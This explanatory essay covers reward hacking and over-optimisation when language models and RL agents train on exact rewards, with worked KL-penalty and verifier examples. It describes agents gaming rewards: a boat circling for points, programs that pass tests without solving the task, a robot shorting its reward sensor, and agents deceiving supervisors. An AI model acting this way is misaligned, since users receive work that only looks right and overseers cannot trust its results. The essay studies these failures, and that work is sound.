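# Reward hacking and over-optimisation when a policy is trained on a known, ground-truth reward

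## What it means to train a policy on a known reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its behaviour a score, called the reward, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. For many tasks nobody can write the reward down, so developers estimate it from people's judgements of the system's output. For other tasks a program can compute it exactly, for example by reading a video game's points total, running a piece of code against its tests, or checking the answer to a sum. Training on an exact reward can still go wrong, even though it avoids estimation errors. Researchers discuss the failures under two names, reward hacking and over-optimisation.

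### Continuing a text so that it sounds positive

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses a test task in which a language model receives the opening of a passage of fiction and has to continue it in a positive tone. The continuation is a couple of dozen tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that such models read and write). A second network, a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews, then scores the result. The reward is the classifier's log odds that the text is a positive review. A passage that the classifier gives an 88% chance of being positive earns about 2, one at 50% earns 0, and one at 12% earns about −2.

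For any prompt x, the language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible continuation y. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution over possible actions is called a policy. In a game, x would be the state of play and y a move. The reward is a function r(x,y), and the basic objective is to maximise its average over the policy's own outputs, written E[r]. Training starts from a model that already writes decent prose, and a frozen copy of that model is the reference policy, π_ref.

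Ordinary gradient descent cannot push the classifier's score back through the text, because text is discrete: a small change in the model's weights changes the probabilities of sentences, never a sentence itself. Policy-gradient methods work around this. They sample some continuations, score each one, and then shift the weights in the direction

(r(x,y) − b) · ∇ ln π(y|x),

where b is a baseline such as the average reward. Continuations that beat the baseline become more probable and the rest become less so. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, name REINFORCE and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the common choices for language models. REINFORCE is more or less the formula above. PPO adds a brake on how far a single update can move the policy from its own recent version, which is a different thing from the penalty, described below, on moving away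 from the reference policy.

That update uses only the number r, so a warm, well-made sentence and a string of junk with the same score are reinforced equally. The update also depends on differences between scores. If every continuation the policy is likely to produce earns the same reward, the sampled rewards give no direction in which to move. Reward variance, the spread of the reward over the current policy's likely outputs, measures how much there is to learn from.

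### Comparisons in place of a score

People can also provide the reward in place of the classifier. Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers to rate texts from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and scores drifted as training changed the texts they saw. So the researchers asked them to choose the best of several continuations instead. Training from such choices is called preference learning.

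To turn choices back into a reward, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Each output has a hidden score, and the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ depends on the gap between the two:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x,y₁) / (exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With equal scores the choice is a coin toss. A gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 4 gives 98%. A learned reward model is a network fitted so that these probabilities match the recorded choices. For each pair with winner y_w and loser y_l, fitting minimises −ln σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)). Ziegler and colleagues had people pick the best of four, and used the same exponential form with four terms in the denominator.

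The formula uses only differences between rewards, so comparisons can't determine the reward's absolute level. Adding 10 to the score of every continuation of one prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it also doesn't change the best policy under the penalised objective introduced below, so the absolute level doesn't matter for training.

Once the reward model exists, training proceeds as it did with the classifier. The whole pipeline is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, is also a form of preference learning, but it skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

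A sentiment classifier can produce the comparisons instead of people, by always marking the higher-scoring continuation as the winner. An experimenter can then train one policy on the known reward and another on comparisons derived from it.

### Three things that go by the name of ground-truth reward

The phrase "ground-truth reward" causes a good deal of confusion because it has several meanings. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues use it in the theory for the score behind people's choices, which nobody can access, and in the experiments for a sentiment classifier that anyone can run. Across the wider literature, it refers to at least three different computable objects.

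One kind of known reward is a scorer that defines the task by stipulation, such as the sentiment classifier. Success means a high output from this particular network, so the reward is exact by definition. But the classifier was fitted to product reviews and does not measure the other things a person would want from "a positive continuation", such as whether a sentence follows from the story, or whether it is a sentence at all. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged this in their parallel task with human labellers, where they asked the labellers to judge style and relied on closeness to the reference policy to keep the text coherent and on topic.

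Another kind of known reward is a verifier, a program that checks an output and accepts or rejects it. A maths verifier compares the final answer with a stored one, and a code verifier runs a test suite. Training against verifiers is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and much of the recent work on reasoning models uses it. According to *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), verifiable rewards are popular because they are deterministic and easy to interpret, but the results of training depend on how robust the checks are. Unlike the sentiment scorer, a verifier checks something that is defined independently of it. Whether a program sorts lists correctly doesn't depend on the test suite, which only checks the program on a few inputs.

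Unlike a stipulated scorer, a verifier can accept an output that fails the intended task. We call such an output an accepted error. For example, if a test suite checks a sorting function on three lists, a program with those three answers typed in passes every test without sorting anything. The hacked share is the fraction of accepted outputs that are accepted errors, so 5 such programs among 100 that pass make a hacked share of 5%. A verifier that checks only the end result also ignores how the policy got there, so a valid derivation and a lucky guess with invented working can earn the same mark. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls verifiable signals narrow for this reason. Whether this is a defect depends on what the designers wanted, since someone who needs only the number may not care about the working.

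The last is a gold reward model, used in experiments on learned rewards where human judgements would cost too much to collect at every step. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) froze a 6-billion-parameter reward model that had been fitted to human choices and used it in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They fitted other reward models to 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then trained policies on the fitted models and used the gold score to measure how well the policies actually performed.

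The gold score is therefore used to evaluate the policy, which never trains on it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a formal treatment from 2026, makes this explicit. In its set-up, the gold reward is never observed, and the training algorithm uses only a substitute calibrated on comparisons. With the classifier and the verifier, by contrast, the policy trains directly on the reward called the ground truth.

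A gold model does not reproduce the disagreement among human labellers. In the main experiments of Gao and colleagues, the response with the higher gold score always won the comparison. In the 2019 sentiment study, by contrast, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four continuations, and their hired labellers agreed with one another only 38% of the time, against 25% for random picks. A gold model also has errors left over from its own training, and an experiment that treats its output as the truth cannot detect them.

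### The KL penalty and the policy it aims at

Almost all of this work adds a second term to the objective, to hold the policy near its starting point. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are:

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), summed over all outputs y.

A toy case makes it concrete. Let the fiction prompt have just three possible continuations, one cheerful, one neutral and one gloomy. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. After some training the policy gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Then

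KL = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.66 − 0.15 − 0.11 = 0.40.

The divergence is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Swapping the distributions changes the result to 0.37, so the divergence is not a true distance, though people in the field often call it one. In practice, there are far too many possible continuations to sum over. Lambert explains in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that practitioners instead sample outputs from the current policy and average the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

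The KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. With the trained policy first, it is large when that policy puts much of its probability on text that the reference policy would hardly ever write. A policy that always produces the cheerful continuation, which has probability 0.2 under the reference policy, has a divergence of ln(1/0.2) = 1.6 nats, compared with 13.8 nats for one that always produces a text to which the reference policy gave a chance of one in a million.

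The full objective is

J(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where the coefficient β sets the price of each nat in units of reward. Some papers fix a KL budget and maximise the reward within it. That comes to much the same thing, since each β corresponds to some amount of divergence.

This objective has an exact solution. Take one prompt and drop x from the notation. Writing both terms as one sum over outputs gives

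J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [ ln( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ].

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the bracket collapses into a single logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The expression under π(y) is nearly a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to one. Let Z be its sum over all outputs, and define

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this leaves

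J(π) = −β · KL(π, π_opt) + β ln Z.

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π_opt. The best policy is the reference policy with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

If the cheerful, neutral and gloomy continuations of the toy prompt receive rewards of 2, 0 and −2, the optimal policy changes with β as follows.

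| β | Cheerful | Neutral | Gloomy | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.42 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.04 | under 0.01 | 1.91 | 1.39 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

An output that the reference policy never produces keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward, because the formula multiplies the reference policy's probability. A rare output can still end up with most of the probability if its reward is high enough compared with β.

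Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained policy approximates the posterior. On their account, training can fail because the target distribution is wrong or because the optimiser does not reach a good target. The derivation above deals only with the target. It allows π to be any distribution, whereas a real policy is a network with finite capacity, trained on samples by a noisy procedure.

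### Reward hacking, over-optimisation and a boat race

The intended goal is what the designers want. A proxy reward is a training reward that differs from that goal. Reward hacking is raising the training reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended goal.

The standard example predates language-model training of this kind. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would still reflect well enough how the agent raced. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they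 reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% higher than human players.

The game computed this reward correctly every time, without human judgements or estimates. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning points given along the way to make a distant objective easier to learn, and observes that these points changed which policy was optimal. On that reading, circling was a better policy than finishing the race under the reward as written, so more training would not have corrected it.

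Over-optimisation occurs when, past some point in training, the policy earns more training reward but achieves less of the intended goal. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, another chapter of the same textbook, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, as judged by the same measure. An over-optimised policy may score well on the proxy even on new examples, but a higher proxy score no longer means better performance on the goal. The boat race is plainly reward hacking, but we can't tell from OpenAI's account whether it is also over-optimisation, because that would require a record of how well the agent raced at earlier stages of training.

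### Two questions

After the boat race, OpenAI suggested several remedies, including having people evaluate the agent's play. The researchers thought a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Human judgement would then be correcting a reward that was already exact. Lambert, in his chapter on over-optimisation, calls it unavoidable in RLHF because the reward there is a learned model, whereas traditional reward functions are meant to capture their environment in full. If so, fitting a model to comparisons would only add error wherever an exact reward exists. Wang and colleagues reject this contrast. They attribute the problem to any scorer that carries less information than the goal, and consider it secondary whether people, another model or a program supplied the score.

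Whether an accurate reward makes preference learning unnecessary depends largely on what "accurate" means. The reward may be exactly what the designers want, as when a user needs only the numerical answer to a sum. It may be exact for a narrower task than the one they had in mind, as in the boat race and, less obviously, the sentiment classifier. Or it may score every output correctly, and training on it may still produce a policy that nobody wants. These cases call for different answers, and much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish them.

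Ziegler and colleagues said the KL penalty keeps the policy's outputs varied, keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and, in their style tasks, supplies part of the task definition. Keeping the policy within that range makes sense for a learned reward model, which has seen only certain kinds of text. It has no obvious application to a stipulated scorer, whose output is correct everywhere by definition. Yet when the same researchers removed the penalty from the classifier task, their policy produced continuations containing runs such as "easily easily easily". The score was still exact, but it did not measure whether the text was readable English.

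Without a penalty, the optimal policy also lacks variety, because it puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or shares it among several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that this happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly, and that a language model that can write only one thing is still undesirable. They concede that for translation or summarising one might care only about the single best output, but they think a full distribution is worth keeping there too, partly because it shows how uncertain the model is.

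## What an exact reward would settle in theory

If a program computes without error a reward that captures everything the designers want, there is a simple argument against preference learning. Anyone with the reward can generate as many comparisons as they like by scoring two outputs and drawing a winner with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and these comparisons add no information to the reward. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) starts from the same observation and adds that preferences arguably carry less information than rewards.

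### Recovering the reward from comparisons

The route back from comparisons to the reward loses very little. Rafailov and colleagues show this with a change of variables. They take the closed-form optimum of the penalised objective and solve it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β ln( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x).

The rescaling constant Z(x) is the same for every output of a given prompt, so the last term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula:

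P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β ln( π_opt(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β ln( π_opt(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) ).

The right-hand side contains only the optimal policy and the reference policy, with no reward. DPO fits it directly by replacing π_opt with the policy being trained, taking the recorded winner as y₁, and minimising −ln of the resulting probability. DPO doesn't have to compute Z, which would be a sum over every possible text.

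For the toy prompt with rewards of 2, 0 and −2, at β = 1, ln Z is 0.70 and the log-ratios of the optimal policy to the reference policy are 1.30, −0.70 and −2.70. These are the original rewards, each lowered by 0.70, so the gaps of 2 remain. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that among all the rewards that differ only by a constant per prompt, exactly one equals β times such a log-ratio. Any reward can therefore be written in terms of a policy, up to that constant. Since the constant doesn't affect the best policy, DPO with unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons and a network able to fit them perfectly would be an indirect way to reach the same policy as penalised reinforcement learning on the known reward.

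The comparisons must be noisy, because the only evidence of how much better an output is comes from how often it wins. If the labeller always picks the higher-scoring output, the data contain only a ranking. Suppose one action always leads to a middling outcome, while another leads to the best or the worst outcome with equal probability. The safe action is better if the rewards for the three outcomes are 1, 0.6 and 0, but the gamble is better if they are 1, 0.4 and 0. Noiseless comparisons between outcomes are identical in the two cases. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that the optimal policy can be indeterminate when comparisons are noiseless, or when their link function (the σ that turns a reward gap into a probability) is unknown. A dataset in which the higher-scoring output always wins, like the one in the DPO sentiment experiment, therefore lacks some of the information in the reward that generated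 it.

Wang, Liu and Jin's main result is that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can find a near-optimal policy from human comparisons of episodes, in as many episodes as it would need with the true reward. The number of comparisons doesn't grow with the number of episodes. Their method places an interface between the algorithm and the people making the comparisons. The interface keeps a set of candidate reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm needs an episode's reward, the interface checks whether the candidates give roughly the same figure for how much better that episode is than one fixed reference episode. If they do, it returns that figure. If they don't, people compare the two episodes many times, and the interface converts the frequency of wins into a reward gap and drops the candidates that no longer fit.

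The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, that the algorithm tolerates small errors in its rewards, and that the link function is known and has a slope of at least some α > 0 over the whole range of possible gaps. The bound on the number of comparisons grows as 1/α², so it can be very large when the slope is small. With the logistic function and gaps of up to 10, α is about 0.000045 and 1/α² is nearly 500 million. An episode that is better by 9 or 10 wins almost every time, so telling those two gaps apart takes an enormous number of trials. This is a worst-case bound, so fewer comparisons may be enough, but someone who already has the reward needs none.

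Human preferences can also be inconsistent with any reward. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. For such cases, Wang, Liu and Jin look for a von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy. Cyclic preferences are a reason to doubt that every goal has an exact reward, but they do not justify collecting comparisons for a goal that has one.

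### When optimising one reward can lower another

Most known rewards are not exact in this full sense, and the theory also covers rewards that are merely close. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare rewards by how they order policies. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

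J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

One reward can be hacked relative to another if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ increases the first reward but decreases the second. A reward cannot be hacked relative to itself, because π would have to earn both less and more than π′ under the same reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner values those two more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot chooses rooms deterministically, because a choice that scores higher on this proxy is never worth less to the owner.

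That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. For example, policy A might clean only the attic, while policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. A earns 1 from the proxy and B earns 0.9, but A is worth 1 to the owner and B is worth 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all stationary stochastic policies (those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state), two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or the two order all policies identically. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights, so each reward defines a direction in which value rises fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small adjustment of the probabilities raises one value and lowers the other. The same result holds for only the near-optimal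 policies, or only the nearly deterministic ones, because small adjustments remain possible there too.

Skalse and colleagues prove a more favourable result for finite sets of policies, where every reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a condition that the original proof used but did not state. The frequencies with which the policies take each action in each state must not all lie on one line. The correction hardly matters for language models, because they assign probabilities to outputs and so fall under the less favourable theorem.

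Under that theorem, a nearly exact reward is hackable however small its error. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the definition as too restrictive for this reason, and Skalse and colleagues call it arguably too strict. They stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. They cite earlier experiments in which Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five. The definition also counts harmless disagreements. A policy that scores badly at washing dishes but solves climate change would make the dishwashing reward hackable, even though training is unlikely to find such a policy.

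If a nearly exact reward is never wrong by more than ε on any output, a policy's average reward is also wrong by at most ε. A policy that scores higher can then be worse than its rival by at most 2ε, since the reward can overrate one policy and underrate the other. This bound is no help with a verifier that awards 1 or 0, because every mistake has size 1. A test suite that wrongly passes one program in ten thousand is nearly exact in the sense of being seldom wrong, but training can make such programs common. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) considered assuming a uniform bound on the error but decided against it, because all their examples of faulty rewards break it.

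### What "exact" has to cover

A reward is safe from hacking, in Skalse and colleagues' sense, only if it ranks policies in the same order as the intended goal. Besides being computed correctly, it has to include everything the designers want and be right about every output the policy can reach, including those nobody has seen yet. It also has to depend on the real state of affairs, whereas many rewards depend on a report of it.

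Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study rewards that omit some of what a person values. In their model the world has several attributes, and a person's utility rises with each. Resources are limited, so there are trade-offs between the attributes. A robot maximises a proxy that depends on only some of them. The model contains no measurement error, so the proxy is an exact reward for a narrower task.

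If the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something that the proxy counts. The result may be tolerable if the minimum values are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the exact condition under which it becomes disastrous. For every level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which means roughly that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Optimising the proxy then eventually pushes the person's utility down to any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns typically produce this condition, because each further gain in a counted attribute is worth less and requires a larger sacrifice of the omitted ones.

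They illustrate the model with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best feasible state has each at 5, for a utility of 20. A proxy that counts only revenue and engagement reaches its maximum with both at about 7.1 and the other two at zero, for a utility of 14.1. In their simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the proxy counts, so over-optimisation can occur without a learned reward.

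The result depends on competition between attributes. If a user wants only the answer to a sum, a reward for the correct answer omits nothing that the policy could sacrifice. A test suite for code omits readability, but readability suffers in this model only if giving it up helps the policy pass more tests. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies for cases where attributes do compete. The first holds the omitted attributes at their starting values, so that any gain on the proxy is a gain in utility. The second lets a person revise the proxy at intervals to count whatever matters most at that point, which gives human judgement a role even where a program measures every counted attribute perfectly. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) makes a broader case for planning on such revisions, because contracts are routinely incomplete and the reasons apply equally to rewards: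 it is hard to foresee every circumstance and hard to specify them all.

A reward can also be correct on every output that anyone has checked and wrong on others, and training changes which outputs the policy produces. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah, which learned to cartwheel under stronger optimisation and outperformed earlier policies by so much that it broke the simulator. A reward working well with weaker policies is therefore limited evidence that it will work with stronger ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the argument to the simulator itself. Even with the correct reward function, one policy can score higher than another in an approximate model of the world and lower in the real world, and such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies.

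Everitt and colleagues deal with reports that differ from the facts. They imagine a house robot which discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In their formalism each state s has a true reward, and a corruption function C_s turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

r_observed(s) = C_s( r_true(s) ).

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" uses a function C_s to map the true reward in state s to the reward the agent observes. In most states C_s changes nothing, but in the shower, where the robot's reward sensor fails, it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The paper describes the boat race in the same way, with the lagoon as the corrupted region, even though the game counted its points correctly. Designers would still fix the two problems differently, by improving the scoring rule for the boat race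 and the sensor for the robot.

An agent cannot detect the fault from observed reward alone, however much it observes. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing each possible world with one in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function is changed so that the observations stay the same. The agent behaves identically in both worlds, so the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other. The robot, for example, cannot rule out that the reward it observes in the shower is correct and the reward it observes everywhere else in the house is corrupt. Without assumptions about the corruption, every policy's worst-case shortfall is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy.

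"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" finds that richer data, such as demonstrations of good behaviour, can sometimes completely remove the effect of systematic sensor errors, because the data does not pass through the same faulty channel. The paper also lists a deceived or improperly influenced supervisor as a source of corruption, so replacing a sensor with human comparisons helps only if the agent can't fool the humans in the states where the sensor fails.

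### When a limited agent needs a different reward

The problems so far have come from inexact rewards, but an older line of work concludes that an agent may do better by its designer's goal when it trains on something else. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues separate the fitness function, which evaluates an agent's whole life, from the reward the agent learns from. Their model is evolution, where reproductive success determines how well an animal does, but curiosity and play also drive its behaviour. Natural selection favoured these drives because they served reproductive success. In their framework, the optimal reward is the one that produces the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it, and this need not be the fitness function itself.

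Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the idea on a simulated bird that hunts for worms in three short corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants to maximise worms eaten, and the designer's reward gives 1 for each worm and 0 otherwise. The alternative reward also rewards actions the bird has not taken recently in its current position. The researchers searched for the weights on these two parts that led the bird to eat the most worms.

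In the first experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. With the designer's reward alone, a bird too far from the worm saw no reward within its horizon and moved at random. The bonus made it explore systematically. The bonus helped most at intermediate planning depths, and at some of them a bird with the bonus did as well as one that planned two steps further without it. With eight or more steps, the bird could plan a path to the worm from anywhere, so the designer's reward was already optimal and the bonus added nothing.

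In the second experiment, the bird could plan almost without limit, but it could see the worm only when standing on it and could not remember where it had looked.

| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 |
| Plans on the designer's reward | 0.0000086 |
| Plans on the best alternative reward | 0.0745 |
| Remembers which places it has searched | 0.1153 |

A bird that moved at random ate about 700 times as many worms as the bird that planned on the exact reward. The best alternative reward put a weight of 0.989 on novelty and 0.147 on eating, and a bird that planned on it did almost two thirds as well as the bird with a memory. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an alternative reward has no advantage over the exact one for an agent without limits, and the first experiment is consistent with this.

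These results weaken the claim that an exact reward is always the best one to train on, but they aren't evidence for human preferences in particular. Sorg and colleagues still needed the exact reward to judge which reward was better to train on. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) places the limitation with the designer rather than the agent. The agent treats the reward it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, and infers the true utility from it.

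None of this theory predicts how an ordinary training run will turn out. Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about the path training takes through the possible policies, so their theorem can't show how often a run reaches a policy that a flawed reward overrates. The equivalence between rewards and comparisons holds for unlimited comparisons and a policy that fits them perfectly. With a finite set of pairs and an imperfect optimiser, either signal could produce the better policy. Language models are limited agents too, but their limits differ from those of a bird with a short planning horizon, and only experiments can show whether an exact reward guides them well.

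## What a KL penalty can and cannot guarantee

The usual safeguard when training on a reward is a KL penalty. Because the penalised objective has an exact solution, much of what the penalty can achieve follows from the mathematics alone.

### Where the penalty came from

The KL penalty was used with known rewards early in its history. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) borrowed it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller collects reward but is penalised for departing from a prior policy. They say they were the first to use it to improve a pretrained sequence model. For their main task, writing melodies, they trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its tunes wandered and got stuck, with 63% of the notes falling in excessively repeated passages. So they wrote a reward by hand, based on a textbook of melodic composition. It gave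 points for staying in key, resolving leaps and repeating motifs, and took off 100 each time the network repeated a note too often.

Three training algorithms that kept the new network close to the pretrained one nearly eliminated the repetition, and listeners preferred the results of all three to the pretrained network's tunes. A fourth network trained on the rules alone. The pretrained network assigned the fourth network's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, or about 1 in 38. Since there were 38 possible actions at each step, the fourth network was playing more or less at random by the standard of real songs.

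Jaques and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep the network's output varied and to preserve what it had learned from real music, because their rules were an incomplete measure of a good tune. Ziegler and colleagues later added a third purpose, keeping the policy where a learned reward model is valid, and only this one depends on the reward being learned.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most RLHF implementations still used the KL penalty in 2026. His examples of runs that have gone wrong include repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer. He also reports that Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on new tasks by several methods and measured how much of their earlier ability the models lost. This forgetting closely tracked the KL divergence between the starting and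 trained models (R² = 0.96), calculated with the two models in the opposite order from the usual penalty. The risk of forgetting is a reason to keep the policy close to the reference policy even when the reward is exact.

The second task in *Sequence Tutor* shows a limit of the KL penalty. Jaques and colleagues trained a network to write the text codes of drug-like molecules, with a reward computed by a chemistry library. They noticed that the network could exploit the reward by repeating a single nitrogen atom or writing a long chain of carbons, so they added specific deductions for both. Even with those deductions and the KL penalty, the trained network tended to write simple, carbon-heavy molecules. More of its codes were valid (36%, up from 30%), but its average on a standard score of drug-likeness dropped from 0.68 to 0.42. They attribute this partly to carbon already being very likely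 under the pretrained network, so that writing more of it added little to the KL divergence.

### The price of a rare behaviour

Take any behaviour, meaning any set of outputs, that the reference policy produces with total probability p. The cheapest way to make the policy always produce it is to keep the outputs in that set in their old proportions and drop everything else. Each remaining output becomes 1/p times as likely, so the log-ratio is the same for all of them and

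KL = −ln p.

A behaviour with a base probability of 1 in 100 costs 4.6 nats. One that is 1 in 22,000 costs 10 nats. The price rises so slowly that squaring the rarity only doubles it. Moving part of the probability is cheaper still. To produce the behaviour in a fraction α of outputs, the policy pays

KL = α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p)),

which for the 1-in-22,000 behaviour and α = 0.5 comes to 4.3 nats.

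These figures are for whole outputs. The divergence of a text is the sum of the divergences of its tokens, so 10 nats over a 500-token answer averages 0.02 nats per token. A policy can therefore stay very close to the reference policy at each token and still do something on every prompt that the reference policy did once in 22,000 attempts.

The KL penalty also depends only on probability. An ingenious correct solution and a trick for fooling the tests incur the same penalty if the reference policy produced them equally often, so a KL budget large enough to allow the solution also allows the trick.

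### A verifier with some false passes

Suppose that on some programming prompt the reference policy writes a correct program 20% of the time, a program that passes the tests without doing the job 2% of the time, and a failing program 78% of the time. The verifier awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and β is 0.25. In the optimal policy, each passing program's probability is multiplied by exp(1/0.25), about 54.6, before rescaling. The three weights are

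0.20 × 54.6 = 10.92, 0.02 × 54.6 = 1.09, and 0.78 × 1 = 0.78,

which sum to 12.79. Dividing by that sum gives 85% correct programs, 8.5% accepted errors and 6% failures, at a divergence of 1.2 nats.

The share of passing programs that are hacks is still 1 in 11, as it was before training. Both kinds of passing program earn 1, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same number, whatever β is. But more programs now pass, so the user gets 85 per thousand that only look right, up from 20.

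Now suppose the trick earns a reward of 3 and an honest solution earns 1, much as circling the lagoon earned more than racing in CoastRunners. At β = 0.25, the trick's weight is 0.02 × exp(12), which is more than 3,000, and the trick accounts for more than 99% of the outputs.

| Reward for the trick | β | Correct | Accepted error | Rejected | Hacked share | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
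| Reference policy | – | 20% | 2% | 78% | 9% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 9% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 85% | 8.5% | 6% | 9% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 32% | 23% | 45% | 42% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.3% | 99.6% | under 0.1% | 99.7% | 3.9 |

The policy used the trick 2% of the time at the start, so switching to it entirely gives a KL divergence of only 3.9 nats (−ln 0.02). Raising β doesn't solve this, because a penalty strong enough to hold back the trick also holds back the correct programs. With these numbers, no value of β gives an optimal policy that is right more than 32% of the time.

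Under the plain pass/fail reward alone, every policy whose programs all pass scores equally well, including one that only cheats. The KL penalty breaks this tie in favour of the policy whose passing programs have the same mix of honest solutions and cheats as the reference policy's. That policy is the target of training, but an actual run can drift to a different mix on the way.

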